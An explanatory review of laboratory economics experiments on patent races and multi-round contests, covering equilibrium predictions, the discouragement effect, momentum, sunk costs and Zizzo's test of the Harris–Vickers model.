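# Laboratory experiments on patent races and tug-of-war contests

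## How race experiments work and what theory predicts

In a patent race, firms spend money on research, and only the first to make the discovery gets the prize, usually a patent that keeps rivals from selling the same invention. Economists class it as a contest, a competition in which rivals try to win a prize by spending resources they cannot get back. Election campaigns, promotion battles inside companies and wars are also contests. A race is a contest with several rounds, in which the earlier rounds can leave one side closer to the finish. In a tug-of-war, the first side to get a set number of victories ahead wins, so each victory for one side cancels one for the other.

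Since the 1980s, game theorists have worked out how players who care only about money should behave in these races, and since the 1990s, experimenters have paid people to play small versions of them. The experimenters compare the theory's predictions with participants' investment, which is the amount a participant spends in one round (researchers also call it "effort", "bid" or "expenditure"). They often ask whether participants overinvest, meaning that they spend more on average than the theory predicts, whether the laggard (the player further from winning) quits, and whether the leader slackens.

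To answer these questions for real firms, one would need to know what each firm spent on the project, how far it had got, and how much an extra dollar would have improved its chances. Outsiders rarely know any of this, and often they do not know that there was a race at all. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, call the empirical work on patent races "extremely limited" because the loser of a race has no patent on file. They instead searched US patent office records for pairs of applications that claimed the same invention at nearly the same time. By that measure, 10 to 11 per cent of patents came out of a race. But the method finds only races in which both firms got far enough to file, so it cannot show whether firms that fall behind tend to quit early.

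Sport supplies plenty of data, but almost all studies of sports contests infer effort from who won, because nobody can measure it directly, as Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012) note in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*. A tennis player who wins the first two sets may have tried harder in the second, or may just be the better player. Case histories have the same weakness. When Celera Genomics set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project, the project sped up and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) takes this as a sign that rivals respond to a threat instead of giving way to it. That may be right, but we don't know what the project would have spent without Celera. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prize, the positions and the odds, and records every investment.

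### What happens in a session

The participants are mostly students. Mago and colleagues ran nine sessions with 12 undergraduates each at Chapman University, and their procedure is close to standard. An experimenter reads the instructions aloud so that everyone knows the others have heard the same rules. The participants then take a quiz, and the experimenter explains any wrong answers before play begins. They sit at computers, may not talk to one another and never learn whom they are playing against.

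In each of 20 periods, the computer paired every participant with a new, randomly chosen opponent. Participants invested "francs", an experimental currency, and lost what they invested whether or not they won. At the end, the experimenters drew two periods at random and paid out the earnings from them in cash, at 25 francs to the dollar. Participants had also received $15 at the start to cover possible losses. A session lasted about 90 minutes, and participants earned $20 on average.

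Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, used longer races, so each of their 94 participants kept the same opponent throughout a race and met a new one in the next. There were ten races, and all counted towards the payment. Before every decision, participants could see both players' past choices, progress and costs. The instructions and quiz took 45 minutes of a two-hour session.

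Much of this procedure addresses a problem that Schmidt (2009) sets out in *The Role of Experiments for the Development of Economic Theories*. Every experiment tests a theory together with background assumptions, such as that the participants understand the game, believe they are playing this game and not a longer one, and care only about their own earnings. If behaviour departs from the prediction, any of these could be at fault. The quiz and the many repetitions help participants understand the game, at least roughly. Random rematching supports the second assumption, since participants who will probably not meet the same opponent next time, and could not recognise them anyway, have little reason to build a reputation or take revenge. The third assumption is harder to ensure because participants may also enjoy winning, which no procedure can prevent, although cash payments do make mistakes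 costly.

### Two rules for picking the winner

Most of the experiments use one of two rules to decide who wins a round. In a lottery contest, investing more raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The usual formula is

chance of winning = own investment / total investment

so a participant who invests 30 against an opponent's 10 wins with a probability of 75 per cent. (Some experimenters raise each investment to a power below one, which gives luck more weight.) In an all-pay auction the highest investment wins for certain, and everyone still pays what they invested.

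What counts as overinvestment depends on the equilibrium prediction: the investment that would occur if every player maximised expected money and correctly foresaw the others' play. For a single lottery contest it takes a few lines to derive. Let the prize be 100, and let one player invest x and the other y. The first player expects to earn

100 · x / (x + y) − x.

A small increase in x raises the expected winnings at the rate 100 · y / (x + y)² and the cost at the rate 1. The player does best where the two rates are equal. The other player faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both invest the same amount. Putting y = x into the condition gives 100 / (4x) = 1, so x = 25. Each player wins half the time and expects to earn 50 − 25 = 25.

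Neither player gains by moving away from this prediction. Against an opponent who invests 25, investing 25 earns 25 on average, while investing 35 earns 23.3 and investing 15 earns 22.5. Participants who miss the prediction by a modest amount therefore lose little. But if both players invest 50, twice the prediction, they earn nothing on average.

In the all-pay auction, players have to be unpredictable, because an opponent could beat any fixed investment below 100 by investing slightly more. With two players and a prize of 100, the equilibrium is for each to pick an amount at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Against such an opponent, investing 40 wins 40 per cent of the time, so the expected winnings are 40, the same as the investment. Every other amount in the range also breaks even on average, so no choice beats any other. Each player invests 50 on average, so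 together they spend the whole value of the prize, compared with half of it in the lottery contest.

### Solving a race from the end

In a race, a player also has to think about what winning the current round will lead to. Game theorists analyze this by backward induction. They solve the last possible round first, work out how much reaching it is worth to each player, then use those values to solve the round before, and so on back to the start.

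Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, analyzes a race in which every round is an all-pay auction between two equal players. When the leader needs one more victory and the laggard needs two, a win for the laggard would level the race and make the next round decisive. But the players' combined expected spending in a decisive round equals the value of the prize, so reaching that round is worth nothing to either of them. The laggard therefore gains nothing, on average, from winning the current round and should invest nothing, which lets the leader take the prize almost unopposed. One round earlier, when each player needs two victories, the winner of the round in effect wins the race, so both players fight for it as if it were the last.

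This is the discouragement effect, in which a laggard cuts investment because a win now is worth less to the laggard than to the leader. The same incentives make players compete fiercely while they are level. The effect is weaker when rounds are lottery contests, because reaching a deciding round is then worth something (25 out of a prize of 100, by the calculation above). In the same position, the leader has 75 at stake and the laggard 25, so the laggard should invest less than the leader but not give up.

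The term "discouragement effect" also refers to a different, debated claim that unequal opponents put in less total effort than equal ones. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) conclude that this claim has no robust theoretical foundation for single-round contests. Their result doesn't apply to the discouragement effect in races, which depends on the value of later rounds.

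Backward induction gets unwieldy if players can react to the full history of play. Theorists therefore usually look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's choice depends only on the current positions in the race. In Kassab and Xie's game, these positions are the two players' distances from the finish, so choices do not depend on how the players got there or how much money they have already spent.

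In some models, any lead is enough to make the laggard quit. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) consider two firms whose chance of a discovery grows with the time they have spent on research. One firm alone would make a profit, but if both stayed in until the discovery, both would expect a loss. One firm starts slightly earlier and, because both gain experience at the same rate, is the first to reach the point where continuing would be profitable even against a rival. From then on it will not leave, so the other firm, which still expects a loss, has to. Both firms can foresee this, so the second firm drops out at once, however short the head start.

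The argument holds only if the laggard cannot overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues also describe races in which the laggard can "leapfrog" the leader. This can happen, for example, when research has two stages and a lucky firm finishes the first early, or when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. In such races, firms may compete hard while they are close, and the laggard drops out only once the gap is wide enough.

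With the laggard gone, the leader has no reason to hurry. Kassab and Xie's game makes this concrete. Players can advance 0, 1 or 2 steps a round by their own investment, and 2 steps cost four times as much as 1. In equilibrium tied players both choose 2. Once the gap is two steps or more, the laggard chooses 0 and the leader goes on at the cheap pace of 1 until the finish. (With a gap of one step, both players randomise.)

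In models where progress depends partly on luck, effort varies more smoothly with the gap between competitors. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader works harder than the laggard and that efforts rise as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same for a two-stage race, in which both firms step up their research if the laggard catches up.

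Doraszelski's model goes the other way. The rate at which a firm makes the discovery at any moment is

λu + γz^ψ

where u is the firm's current research, z is the knowledge it has built up, and λ, γ and ψ are fixed numbers. If γ is zero, past work is useless and no firm can really be ahead. If γ is positive, a firm with a large stock of knowledge may succeed soon even if it does little today, so it can afford to cut back. The laggard has no such cushion, and as the race goes on it ends up working harder than the leader. Doraszelski cites four field studies, published between 1973 and 1997, in which firms that were behind did try to catch up, at least in some cases. So there is no single prediction for races in general. A laggard who fights on in the laboratory contradicts the equilibrium of the particular game the experimenter wrote, and the same behaviour might be sensible in a game with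 other rules.

### Levels and directions

Theory can predict a level, such as "each player invests 25", or a direction, such as "the leader invests more than the laggard". One prediction can easily fail while the other holds. Suppose that winning gives participants a pleasure worth 20 to them, on top of the money. In the single lottery contest with a prize of 100, they then play for 120 and invest 30 instead of 25, so the level prediction fails. But if the experimenter doubles the prize to 200, they raise their investment to 55, and the prediction that a larger prize draws more investment holds.

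In many of the experiments, participants spend more than theory predicts, but their spending varies in the direction it predicts. In one version of Mago and colleagues' game, participants invested 60.8 francs in total over a contest, compared with an equilibrium prediction of 32. As theory predicts, first-round winners invested more in the second round than first-round losers did (37.0 versus 28.1). Kassab and Xie found wasted spending in races with an uneven start, where theory predicts none, but less than in races with an even start.

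Predictions about who invests more are also easier to satisfy, because a theory can get the order right for the wrong reasons. First-round winners might invest more because success makes them confident, and Mago and colleagues had to design their experiment to separate this explanation from the strategic one. Even the predicted order does not always hold. In the patent race experiment in Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), leaders invested more than laggards only when the laggards were far behind.

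The difference between levels and directions matters most for slackening, because the word can mean that a leader invests less than when the players were tied or less than the equilibrium prediction for a leader. In Kassab and Xie's game, a player who drops from 2 to 1 after getting two steps ahead has slackened in the first sense but is investing exactly what the theory predicts. When participants overinvest in every position, a leader can invest less than when tied but more than the theory predicts. For example, if the theory predicts 20 when tied and 10 when ahead, a participant who invests 40 and then 20 has halved their investment on taking the lead but is still investing twice the predicted amount.

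## The best-of-three contest: effort after one early win

The best-of-three contest is the smallest race in which a player can fall behind and still recover. Two players compete round by round, and the first to win two rounds takes the prize, so the only possible lead is one round to nil. Mago and colleagues used this contest to measure how one early win changes the behaviour of two initially equal players. They built on Klumpp and Polborn's 2006 model of US presidential primaries, in which candidates spend money state by state and an early victory makes later ones more likely.

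### Solving the contest from round 3

Suppose the prize is 100 francs and every round is a lottery contest. If the players reach round 3, they play an ordinary single lottery contest, in which each invests 25 francs and expects to earn 25.

That leaves the leader with 75 at stake in round 2 and the laggard with 25. Let the leader invest x and the laggard y. The condition for the best investment has the same form as in the single contest:

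75 · y / (x + y)² = 1 for the leader

25 · x / (x + y)² = 1 for the laggard

These conditions imply that 75y = 25x, so the leader invests three times as much as the laggard. Putting x = 3y into the leader's condition gives 75 / (16y) = 1, so the laggard invests about 4.7 and the leader about 14.1. The leader wins the round three times out of four. From here on, the leader expects to earn 67.2 (a three-quarters chance of 100, plus a one-quarter chance of 25, minus 14.1), and the laggard expects to earn 1.6.

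Winning round 1 instead of losing it is therefore worth 67.2 − 1.6 = 65.6 to each player. Each invests a quarter of that, about 16.4, as in any single lottery contest between equals.

A player's expected total effort is 16.4 for round 1, plus the average of 14.1 and 4.7 for round 2, plus a quarter of 25 for round 3, which is played one time in four. That comes to about 32. Each player wins the prize half the time, so each expects a profit of about 18. Mago and colleagues list the same predictions, to the decimal, for this version of their experiment.

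In equilibrium, both players should invest less after round 1. The laggard should cut investment by more than two thirds, and the leader by a little, because the laggard is now less of a threat. The winner of round 1 should win the prize 87.5 per cent of the time.

### What the students invested

The 108 students each played one of three versions for 20 periods. The first was the pure lottery worked out here. The second added a prize of 25 francs for each round won. The third kept these prizes but made luck matter more, by raising each investment to the power of 0.4 before calculating the odds. With that change, investing 50 against 30 wins about 55 per cent of the time instead of 63.

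The table shows average investment in francs, with the equilibrium prediction in parentheses.

| | Pure lottery | Round prizes | Round prizes and extra luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 22.2 (16.4) | 27.2 (21.2) | 22.3 (7.5) |
| Round 2, leader | 28.5 (14.1) | 37.0 (22.0) | 24.4 (7.5) |
| Round 2, laggard | 23.5 (4.7) | 28.1 (13.2) | 23.3 (7.5) |
| Round 3, winner of round 2 | 33.2 (25.0) | 40.6 (31.3) | 25.3 (12.5) |
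| Round 3, loser of round 2 | 31.7 (25.0) | 38.1 (31.3) | 24.3 (12.5) |
| Total per player | 60.8 (32.0) | 76.3 (50.5) | 58.2 (21.3) |

(In their running text, Mago and colleagues swap the round 2 figures of the first two versions and give 37.0 and 28.1 for the pure lottery. Their own table has them as shown here, and only this arrangement adds up to the totals.)

Participants spent more than predicted in every round of every version. In the pure lottery they spent almost twice the predicted amount and lost 10.9 francs per contest, compared with a predicted gain of 18. Spending fell as they gained experience but was still well above the prediction in the last five periods.

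In the pure lottery, players who were level invested about a third more than predicted, leaders invested twice the predicted amount, and laggards invested five times the predicted amount. Round 2 accounts for well over half of the 29 francs of overinvestment. Some of the rest arose because round 3 was played more often than predicted. Since laggards invested so much, only 61 per cent of contests ended after two rounds, compared with a predicted 75 per cent.

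The predictions about the direction of effects were more accurate. Participants invested most in round 3, as predicted, and they invested more when there were round prizes and less when luck counted for more. But the last two effects were weaker than predicted. Removing the round prizes cut total investment by 20 per cent rather than the predicted 37 per cent, and adding luck cut it by 24 per cent rather than 58 per cent.

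### Strategic and psychological momentum

In the pure lottery, leaders invested more than laggards in round 2 (28.5 against 23.5). There are at least two possible explanations. Strategic momentum comes from the stakes, since the round is worth 75 francs to the leader and 25 to the laggard. Psychological momentum comes from the experience of winning or losing, which may make winners confident and losers dispirited regardless of the stakes. Either would make the leader invest more, so the pure lottery cannot separate them.

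The version with extra luck can separate strategic momentum from psychological momentum, because Mago and colleagues chose its numbers so that the stakes in round 2 are equal. Round 3 is worth 125 francs to the winner, including the round prize. Since luck weakens the return on investment, each player should invest only 12.5 in that round and expect to earn 50. In round 2, the leader gets 125 by winning and 50 by losing, a difference of 75. The laggard gets 75 by winning, made up of the round prize of 25 and the 50 expected from round 3, and nothing by losing, so the difference is also 75. Strategic momentum therefore disappears, and any remaining gap in investment would point to psychology. Leaders invested 24.4 and laggards 23.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

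Round 3 provides another test, since the players are level again and have equal stakes in every version. If winning makes players more confident, the player who has just won round 2 should invest more than the one who has just lost it. The round 2 winners invested slightly more in all three versions, by 1.0 to 2.5 francs, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Winning a whole contest did not lead participants to invest more at the start of the next one either. Mago and colleagues conclude that the momentum in their data is strategic. Malueg and Yates reached the same view in 2010 from the results of tennis matches between equally skilled players.

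A third possibility is that leaders are people who habitually invest more. Participants varied widely in the pure lottery, where one averaged 11.3 francs per contest and another averaged 127.9. Those who habitually invest a lot tend to win round 1, so leaders would outspend laggards in round 2 even if nobody responded to the score.

In *New Hampshire Effect*, Irfanoglu, Mago and Sheremeta (2015) report averages for the pure lottery that match those of Mago and colleagues in every round, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same 36 students. In round 1, before either player was ahead, the eventual leaders invested 26.7 francs and the eventual laggards 17.8. The gap narrowed from 8.9 francs before the early win to 5.0 francs after it, because leaders raised their investment slightly and laggards raised theirs by nearly a third.

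That doesn't prove that falling behind makes people try harder. Participants who invested more than usual in round 1 were more likely to win it, and would tend to return to their normal level in round 2, which narrows the gap. Comparing levels in round 2 exaggerates the effect of an early win, while comparing changes since round 1 understates it. The version with extra luck doesn't fully settle the question either, because big spenders win round 1 less reliably when luck counts for more, so a gap caused by differences between people would also shrink.

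The two papers drew opposite conclusions from what seem to be the same sessions. Mago and colleagues found the round 2 gap significant, while Irfanoglu and colleagues did not and reported no evidence of strategic momentum. They pointed out that the winner of round 1 won the contest 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 75 per cent expected if each round were a coin toss, since a player who is one round up has two chances to win one more.

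Mago and Sheremeta (2017), in *New Hampshire Effect*, expanded the experiment to 144 students, half of whom played the pure lottery. In this larger sample, leaders invested 27.0 francs in round 2 and laggards 19.7, a significant difference. The winner of round 1 took the prize 83 per cent of the time, significantly more often than if coin tosses had decided the later rounds. They therefore report that an early win does confer an advantage. However, the gap of 7.3 francs was smaller than the predicted 9.4, and winners of round 1 had already outspent losers by 6.0 francs in that round.

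Laggards did not quit and leaders did not slacken in any of the samples. In the larger sample, leaders invested 25.1 in round 1 and 27.0 in round 2, and laggards invested 19.1 and 19.7, although both were predicted to invest less in round 2. Laggards did learn to some extent. In the smaller sample, Irfanoglu and colleagues found that laggards' round 2 investment fell from 28.3 in the first ten periods to 18.7 in the last ten, which is still four times the prediction.

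### One round at a time or all at once

If players who fell behind gave up, as they should, players would spend less in a contest held in stages. Irfanoglu and colleagues tested this by comparing the pure lottery with a simultaneous contest, in which players choose their investments for all three rounds at once and whoever wins at least two takes the prize. The question comes from American politics, where candidates who lose the first presidential primary, in New Hampshire, often drop out. A sequence of primaries might therefore cost candidates less than a single national primary.

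In the simultaneous contest, a round matters only if the players split the other two, which happens half the time when they are equally matched. Each round is therefore worth 50 francs, and each player is predicted to invest a quarter of that, 12.5, in each round, for a total of 37.5. The predicted total is 32 when the rounds come one after another.

Participants instead spent more in the sequential contest. In the first sample they spent 60.8 francs in the sequential contest and 38.1 in the simultaneous one. In the larger sample the averages were 56.0 and 40.3, so playing in sequence raised spending by almost 40 per cent, whereas theory predicted a fall of about 15 per cent. The difference narrowed with practice, but participants still spent more in the sequential contest in the second half of the sessions (49.0 against 37.8). This is a more serious failure of the theory than ordinary overinvestment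 because the predicted direction was wrong as well as the level.

Total spending in the simultaneous contest came close to the prediction, but no participant spread their investment evenly across the three rounds, as the equilibrium requires. Many concentrated on two rounds and neglected the third. Mago and Sheremeta found that participants' two largest investments averaged 16.3 francs each and their smallest averaged 7.7. In about a quarter of cases the smallest was 1 franc or less. They suggest that participants might have overspent in this contest too if they had contested all three rounds. The total may therefore be close to the prediction partly by accident.

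In *Multi-battle contests* (2016), Mago and Sheremeta ran best-of-three contests in which every round was an all-pay auction rather than a lottery. When the rounds are played in sequence, theory predicts that the loser of round 1 will invest nothing afterwards. Participants instead invested less than predicted in round 1 and more than predicted later, and many contests went to a third round. Total spending exceeded the prediction whether the rounds were played in sequence or simultaneously, but the two totals were similar. So laggards also keep investing when theory gives them no reason to, while the extra spending in sequential play may be specific to lottery contests.

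### Money already spent

Mago and colleagues consider sunk costs as a possible reason why participants spend more when the rounds come one at a time. A sunk cost is money that a player has already spent and cannot get back. A player who maximises expected earnings ignores sunk costs, but people often do not. Someone who has put 40 francs into a contest may invest more in the last round so as not to have wasted them. This cannot happen in a simultaneous contest, because nobody has spent anything before choosing.

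Mago and colleagues tested the idea by checking whether participants who invested more in rounds 1 and 2 also invested more in round 3. They did, both in the full data and in each version separately. But the same correlation would appear if some participants tended to invest more in every round, regardless of what they had already spent, and participants clearly differed in this way.

Mago and Sheremeta acknowledged the problem and ran a better test with 60 more students. Round 1 was now free, and the computer picked its winner at random. Rounds 2 and 3 were the same as in the ordinary sequential contest, so the predictions for them did not change, but nobody entered round 2 having already spent money.

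| Average investment in francs | Prediction | Ordinary round 1 | Free, random round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, leader | 14.1 | 27.0 | 22.1 |
| Round 2, laggard | 4.7 | 19.7 | 15.2 |
| Round 3 | 25.0 | 29.7 | 21.5 |

Investment fell by about a fifth in round 2 and by more than a quarter in round 3, where it was no longer significantly different from the prediction. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, since the experimenters removed the earlier spending themselves. It is not conclusive, because making round 1 free also means participants reach round 2 without having competed for anything, which could lower their investment by weakening their urge to win.

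Sunk costs also leave much of the overinvestment unexplained. Laggards still invested more than three times the predicted amount when the first round was free. In the ordinary contest, laggards had spent less than leaders in round 1, so the sunk-cost effect should have been weaker for them, yet they exceeded their predicted investment by a larger factor than leaders did. Mago and Sheremeta therefore add that participants may enjoy winning for its own sake.

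The computer chose the leaders at random in the free first round, so big spenders were no more likely to be ahead than behind. Leaders still invested 45 per cent more than laggards (22.1 against 15.2). This is the cleanest evidence in these lottery experiments that being ahead itself makes people invest more, as strategic momentum implies.

### An early win when effort is real

In all of these contests, "effort" means typing in a number of francs. Skill plays no part, so winning a round doesn't show who is better. In *How success breeds success*, Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) instead had 438 students at two Australian universities type 20-character strings backwards for up to ten minutes a round. A student's chance of winning a round was their share of the strings that the pair completed, and the first to win two rounds received 20 Australian dollars. Students could stop early, and every second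 they worked cost them half a cent.

Descamps and colleagues wanted the students in each pair to be as evenly matched as possible. They measured everyone's performance beforehand, paired the best with the second best, the third with the fourth and so on, and told the students how they had formed the pairs. After each round, the students learned who had won but not how many strings either had completed.

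This design avoids the problem that winners and losers may be different kinds of people. Among students who had, say, a 50 per cent chance of winning round 1, the computer's draw alone decided who won. Descamps and colleagues compared winners with losers whose chances had been nearly the same. Winning round 1 led students to complete 4.0 more strings in round 2, where the average was about 19. They worked almost two minutes longer and typed faster, and their chance of winning round 2 rose by 20 percentage points.

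To find out why, Descamps and colleagues ran three altered versions of the contest:

- **Random first round.** A simulated die decided round 1. The leader still had more at stake than the laggard, but had not earned the lead. Being ahead raised output by 0.9 strings, which was not statistically significant.
- **Random third round.** The die decided round 3, so reaching it cost no effort and was worth 10 dollars to either player. Both players then had 10 dollars at stake in round 2, which removes strategic momentum. An early win still raised output by 2.7 strings, a significant effect.
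- **Random third round with full results.** This was the same, except that after round 1 the students saw both players' output, working time and chances of winning. Knowing who had won the draw then told them nothing more about who was stronger. The effect fell to 0.3 strings and was not significant.

Descamps and colleagues conclude that an early win helps because winners take it as a sign that they are the stronger player. The students' estimates support this. At one of the universities, the experimenters asked students how likely they were to outperform their opponent in round 2. An early win raised their estimates by 19 points in the full contest and by 13 points with a random third round, but had no effect when the students had seen the full results.

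This explanation does not fit neatly into either strategic or psychological momentum. Standard models assume that players already know how strong they and their opponents are, so they learn nothing from a win. If they do not know, a winner who tries harder may be reasoning sensibly, because effort can be more worthwhile for a player who is likely to be stronger. But many students in this experiment did not reason very far ahead. Descamps and colleagues gave some of them puzzles that required looking several moves ahead, and only 11 per cent solved the hardest.

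The evidence that displaying full results changed the effect of an early win is only suggestive, and weaker than the evidence for the main result. With the display, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect ran from −2.8 to 3.5 strings, which includes the 2.7 strings found without the display.

The typing and investment experiments conflict less on psychological momentum than they seem to. In the investment game, players see both investments after every round and can work out the odds, so the draw reveals nothing about ability. This makes the game similar to the typing contest with full results, and winning alone did not make people try significantly harder in either one. The investment experiments don't test what happens when a win reveals something about ability, as it would for most firms and athletes.

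The results conflict mainly on strategic momentum. When chance decided round 1, leaders in Mago and Sheremeta's contest invested far more than laggards, while leaders in the typing contest worked hardly any harder than laggards. One likely reason is that the typing contest gave leaders a smaller incentive. In the investment game, the leader has three times as much at stake as the laggard because round 3 is so expensive. Ten minutes of typing cost a student at most 3 dollars, so in money terms round 3 was worth at least 7 dollars to each player. The leader therefore had at most 13 dollars at stake and the laggard at least 7, a ratio of less than two to one. The difference would have been larger for students who hated the typing. The typing experiment could also have missed a modest strategic response, because its estimate for a random first round is compatible with an effect of up to 3.3 strings.

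## An early patent race experiment: Zizzo's test of Harris and Vickers

A best-of-three contest is too short for studying what happens as the gap between competitors widens, because nobody can be more than one round ahead. In Zizzo's 2002 experiment, participants raced to complete ten steps, and Zizzo compared their investment with the predictions of a model that Harris and Vickers had published 15 years earlier.

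Harris and Vickers wanted to combine luck with firms' ability to react to each other, two features that other theorists had mostly studied separately. In the best-known models from around 1980, discovery depended on luck, but each firm chose its research effort once and could not react to a rival's progress. Other models, including Harris and Vickers's own earlier ones, let firms react to each other but left out luck, and one firm usually had no serious rival almost from the start. In the combined model, a firm that falls behind still has a chance of winning and can decide how hard to try.

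### Solving the model step by step

Vickers's (1985) doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, solves a version of the race numerically. Two firms compete for a prize, which we can set at 100, and the first to complete a given number of research steps wins it. At every moment each firm chooses an effort x. Its chance of completing the next step within a short time t is about x · t, and it pays x²/2 per unit of time, so working twice as fast costs four times as much per unit of time. Both firms know how many steps each has left, and neither minds waiting for the prize.

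Call the amount a firm expects to earn from a position, after all further costs, the value of that position. The firm's best effort is then

x = value after completing the next step − value now

so a firm works hard when the next step would improve its prospects a lot.

Suppose both firms have one step left, and let W be the value of that position. Completing the step brings in 100, so the rule gives x = 100 − W. Each firm wins half the time. The race lasts 1/(2x) on average and costs each firm x²/2 per unit of time, or x/4 in total, so W = 50 − x/4. Substituting this into x = 100 − W gives x = 50 + x/4, so x is 66.7 and W is 33.3.

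Now suppose the leader has one step left and the laggard two. If the leader completes the next step it gets 100, and if the laggard does, the firms are level and each expects 33.3. The next step therefore makes a difference of 66.7 to the leader and 33.3 to the laggard. Solving the conditions for the two firms together gives an effort of about 38 for the leader and 25 for the laggard. The leader completes the next step first 60 per cent of the time and wins the prize about 80 per cent of the time.

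Vickers repeated the calculation for every position in a three-step race. The table shows a firm's effort, rounded, for a prize of 100.

| | Rival has 1 step left | Rival has 2 steps left | Rival has 3 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm has 1 step left | 67 | 38 | 17 |
| Firm has 2 steps left | 25 | 36 | 31 |
| Firm has 3 steps left | 7 | 19 | 30 |

The leader always exerts more effort than the laggard (38 against 25, 31 against 19, and 17 against 7). The leader is close to the prize and has a valuable position to lose, while a laggard who completes a step still has most of the race left. Since more effort always costs more, the leader also spends more per unit of time.

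Tied firms work harder as they near the finish, with effort rising from 30 with three steps left to 36 with two and 67 with one. A tied firm's effort is always two thirds of the difference in value between winning and losing the next step. With one step left, that difference is the whole prize of 100. With two left, it is only 54, because the firm that wins the step becomes the leader, a position worth 62, and the other becomes the laggard, a position worth 8.

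Competition also fades as the gap widens. If the leader has one step left, the firms' combined effort is 133 when they are level, 63 when the laggard is one step behind and 24 when it is two behind. At a gap of two, losing the next step would still leave the leader in a position worth 62, so the leader has only 38 at stake and the laggard has 8. In the limit the leader behaves like a monopolist, a firm with no rival, which in this model would work as slowly as possible because waiting carries no penalty.

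A firm can reduce its effort as it nears the finish. If its rival has three steps left, a firm's effort is 31 when it has two steps left but 17 when it has one. Moving closer to the prize also widens its lead, and the wider lead lowers effort by more than being closer to the prize raises it.

Harris and Vickers proved the predictions about leaders and gaps for a tug-of-war, where the state of play depends only on the gap between the players. In Vickers's version, a leader who is one step ahead works as hard as when level, and the laggard works half as hard. At a gap of two, the leader works half as hard as when level, and the laggard an eighth as hard. Harris and Vickers obtained the same results for a race to a fixed finish only under certain conditions. Vickers warned that the numbers in the table depend on a particular cost formula, although he saw no reason to think that the pattern did.

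Zizzo's participants raced to a fixed finish, so the more general proof does not cover their races. But extending Vickers's calculation to longer races changes little. When the leader has four steps left and the rival has five, the leader works at 29 and the rival at 15. Firms tied with four or five steps left work at 28, only slightly less than with three. Far from the finish, effort therefore depends almost entirely on the gap between the firms, and tied firms should keep their effort steady until the last two or three steps, when it should rise sharply.

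### What Zizzo found

Sbriglia and Hey had already staged a research race in the laboratory. In *Experiments in Multi-Stage R&D Competition* (1994), participants paid to search for the right combination in a puzzle. The combination stood for a patentable invention. Winners searched systematically and invested more, while losers never settled on a workable search procedure. Solving a puzzle is closer to real research than choosing a number is, but it is hard to say how much the participants should have invested, because the value of another attempt depended on how well each participant searched. Winners may have invested more because a good method let them expect more from each attempt, or they may have won because they invested more.

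Zizzo avoided this problem by testing a model in which investment gives a known chance of progress. He concluded that the evidence gave the model only limited support.

The prediction about tied rivals had the most support. Tied participants invested more when they were nearer the end. However, investment generally tended to rise with progress, and Zizzo had no explanation for this. Tied participants may therefore have been following the general pattern rather than responding to the higher stakes of a close finish.

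A correlation between progress and investment is consistent with the model. In Vickers's table, effort averaged over the rival's three possible positions rises from 19 with three steps left to 31 with two and 41 with one, partly because a laggard who makes progress is also catching up. To distinguish the model from a general habit of investing more as the race goes on, one can look at cases where their predictions differ. The model predicts that tied rivals will invest about the same amount through most of a ten-step race, and that a leader who pulls away near the end will invest less. Another way is to remove the finish line, as Zizzo later did with Breitmoser and Tan.

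The predictions about the gap did worse. Zizzo found that investment mostly did not vary with the gap as the model implies, and leaders invested no more than laggards unless the laggards were far behind. This is a large discrepancy, because in the extended calculation a leader one step ahead in the middle of a race should work almost twice as hard as the laggard. Participants may have thought a lead of a step or two out of ten was too small to matter with so much of the race left. In the model, a small lead matters a great deal because both players foresee that it tends to grow.

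The race also did not approach monopoly as the gap widened, although the theory predicted that the laggard would almost drop out and the leader would slow down in response. Participants did respond somewhat to the gap, since leaders outspent laggards who were far behind.

### Could the budget limit explain the results?

Zizzo's participants had a limited budget. Mago and colleagues object that this mixes the problem of how to respond to being ahead or behind with the problem of how to spread a fixed sum over many rounds. In the Harris and Vickers model, a firm can always buy more effort at the same price. A participant on a budget also has to consider that money spent now might do more good later. If someone invests little while ahead, we can't tell from the amount whether they are slackening, saving or short of money.

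The objection weakens the finding about leaders most. Suppose two participants start with 100 each, and over five rounds one invests 12 a round and the other 8. The bigger spender is more likely to be ahead, but has 40 left against the other's 60. The leader then has less money just when, in theory, the leader should invest more. Without a budget limit, as in the best-of-three contests, the bias is in the opposite direction, because habitual big spenders can take the lead and keep spending heavily.

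But a shortage of money does not explain why leaders outspent laggards who were far behind. Those laggards had probably spent no more than the leaders, so on average they should have had at least as much left. They still invested less, which suggests that they were at least somewhat discouraged or were saving for a recovery that never came.

The effect of a budget on tied players near the finish is less clear. Mago and colleagues describe the experiment as a race to win ten rounds. If so, two players who are tied with one step to go have already played 18 rounds and have only one more to play. Participants who had spread their money evenly over a race of average length would have little left by then, so a budget could produce rising investment only if participants deliberately saved money for the end. They might do so out of caution, or because the stakes are higher in the last rounds, which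 is the motive in the model. If they saved because of the higher stakes, the budget would change the size of the increase but not cause it.

The objection is weakest against the finding that races did not approach monopoly. A budget limits how much laggards can spend, and it could encourage them to continue only if unspent money was worth little to them. Laggards also kept investing when there was no budget limit. In the pure lottery version of the best-of-three contest, they invested five times the predicted amount.

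In the best-of-three contest, by contrast, leaders did invest more than laggards, and they did so again in Kassab and Xie's later patent race. This is consistent with the view that the budget hid a difference between leaders and laggards in Zizzo's data, but does not prove it. The best-of-three contest is also much shorter. A player who loses its first round is one defeat away from losing the contest, whereas a player one step behind early in a ten-step race has plenty of time to recover. To isolate the effect of the budget, an experimenter would have to run the same ten-step race with and without one.

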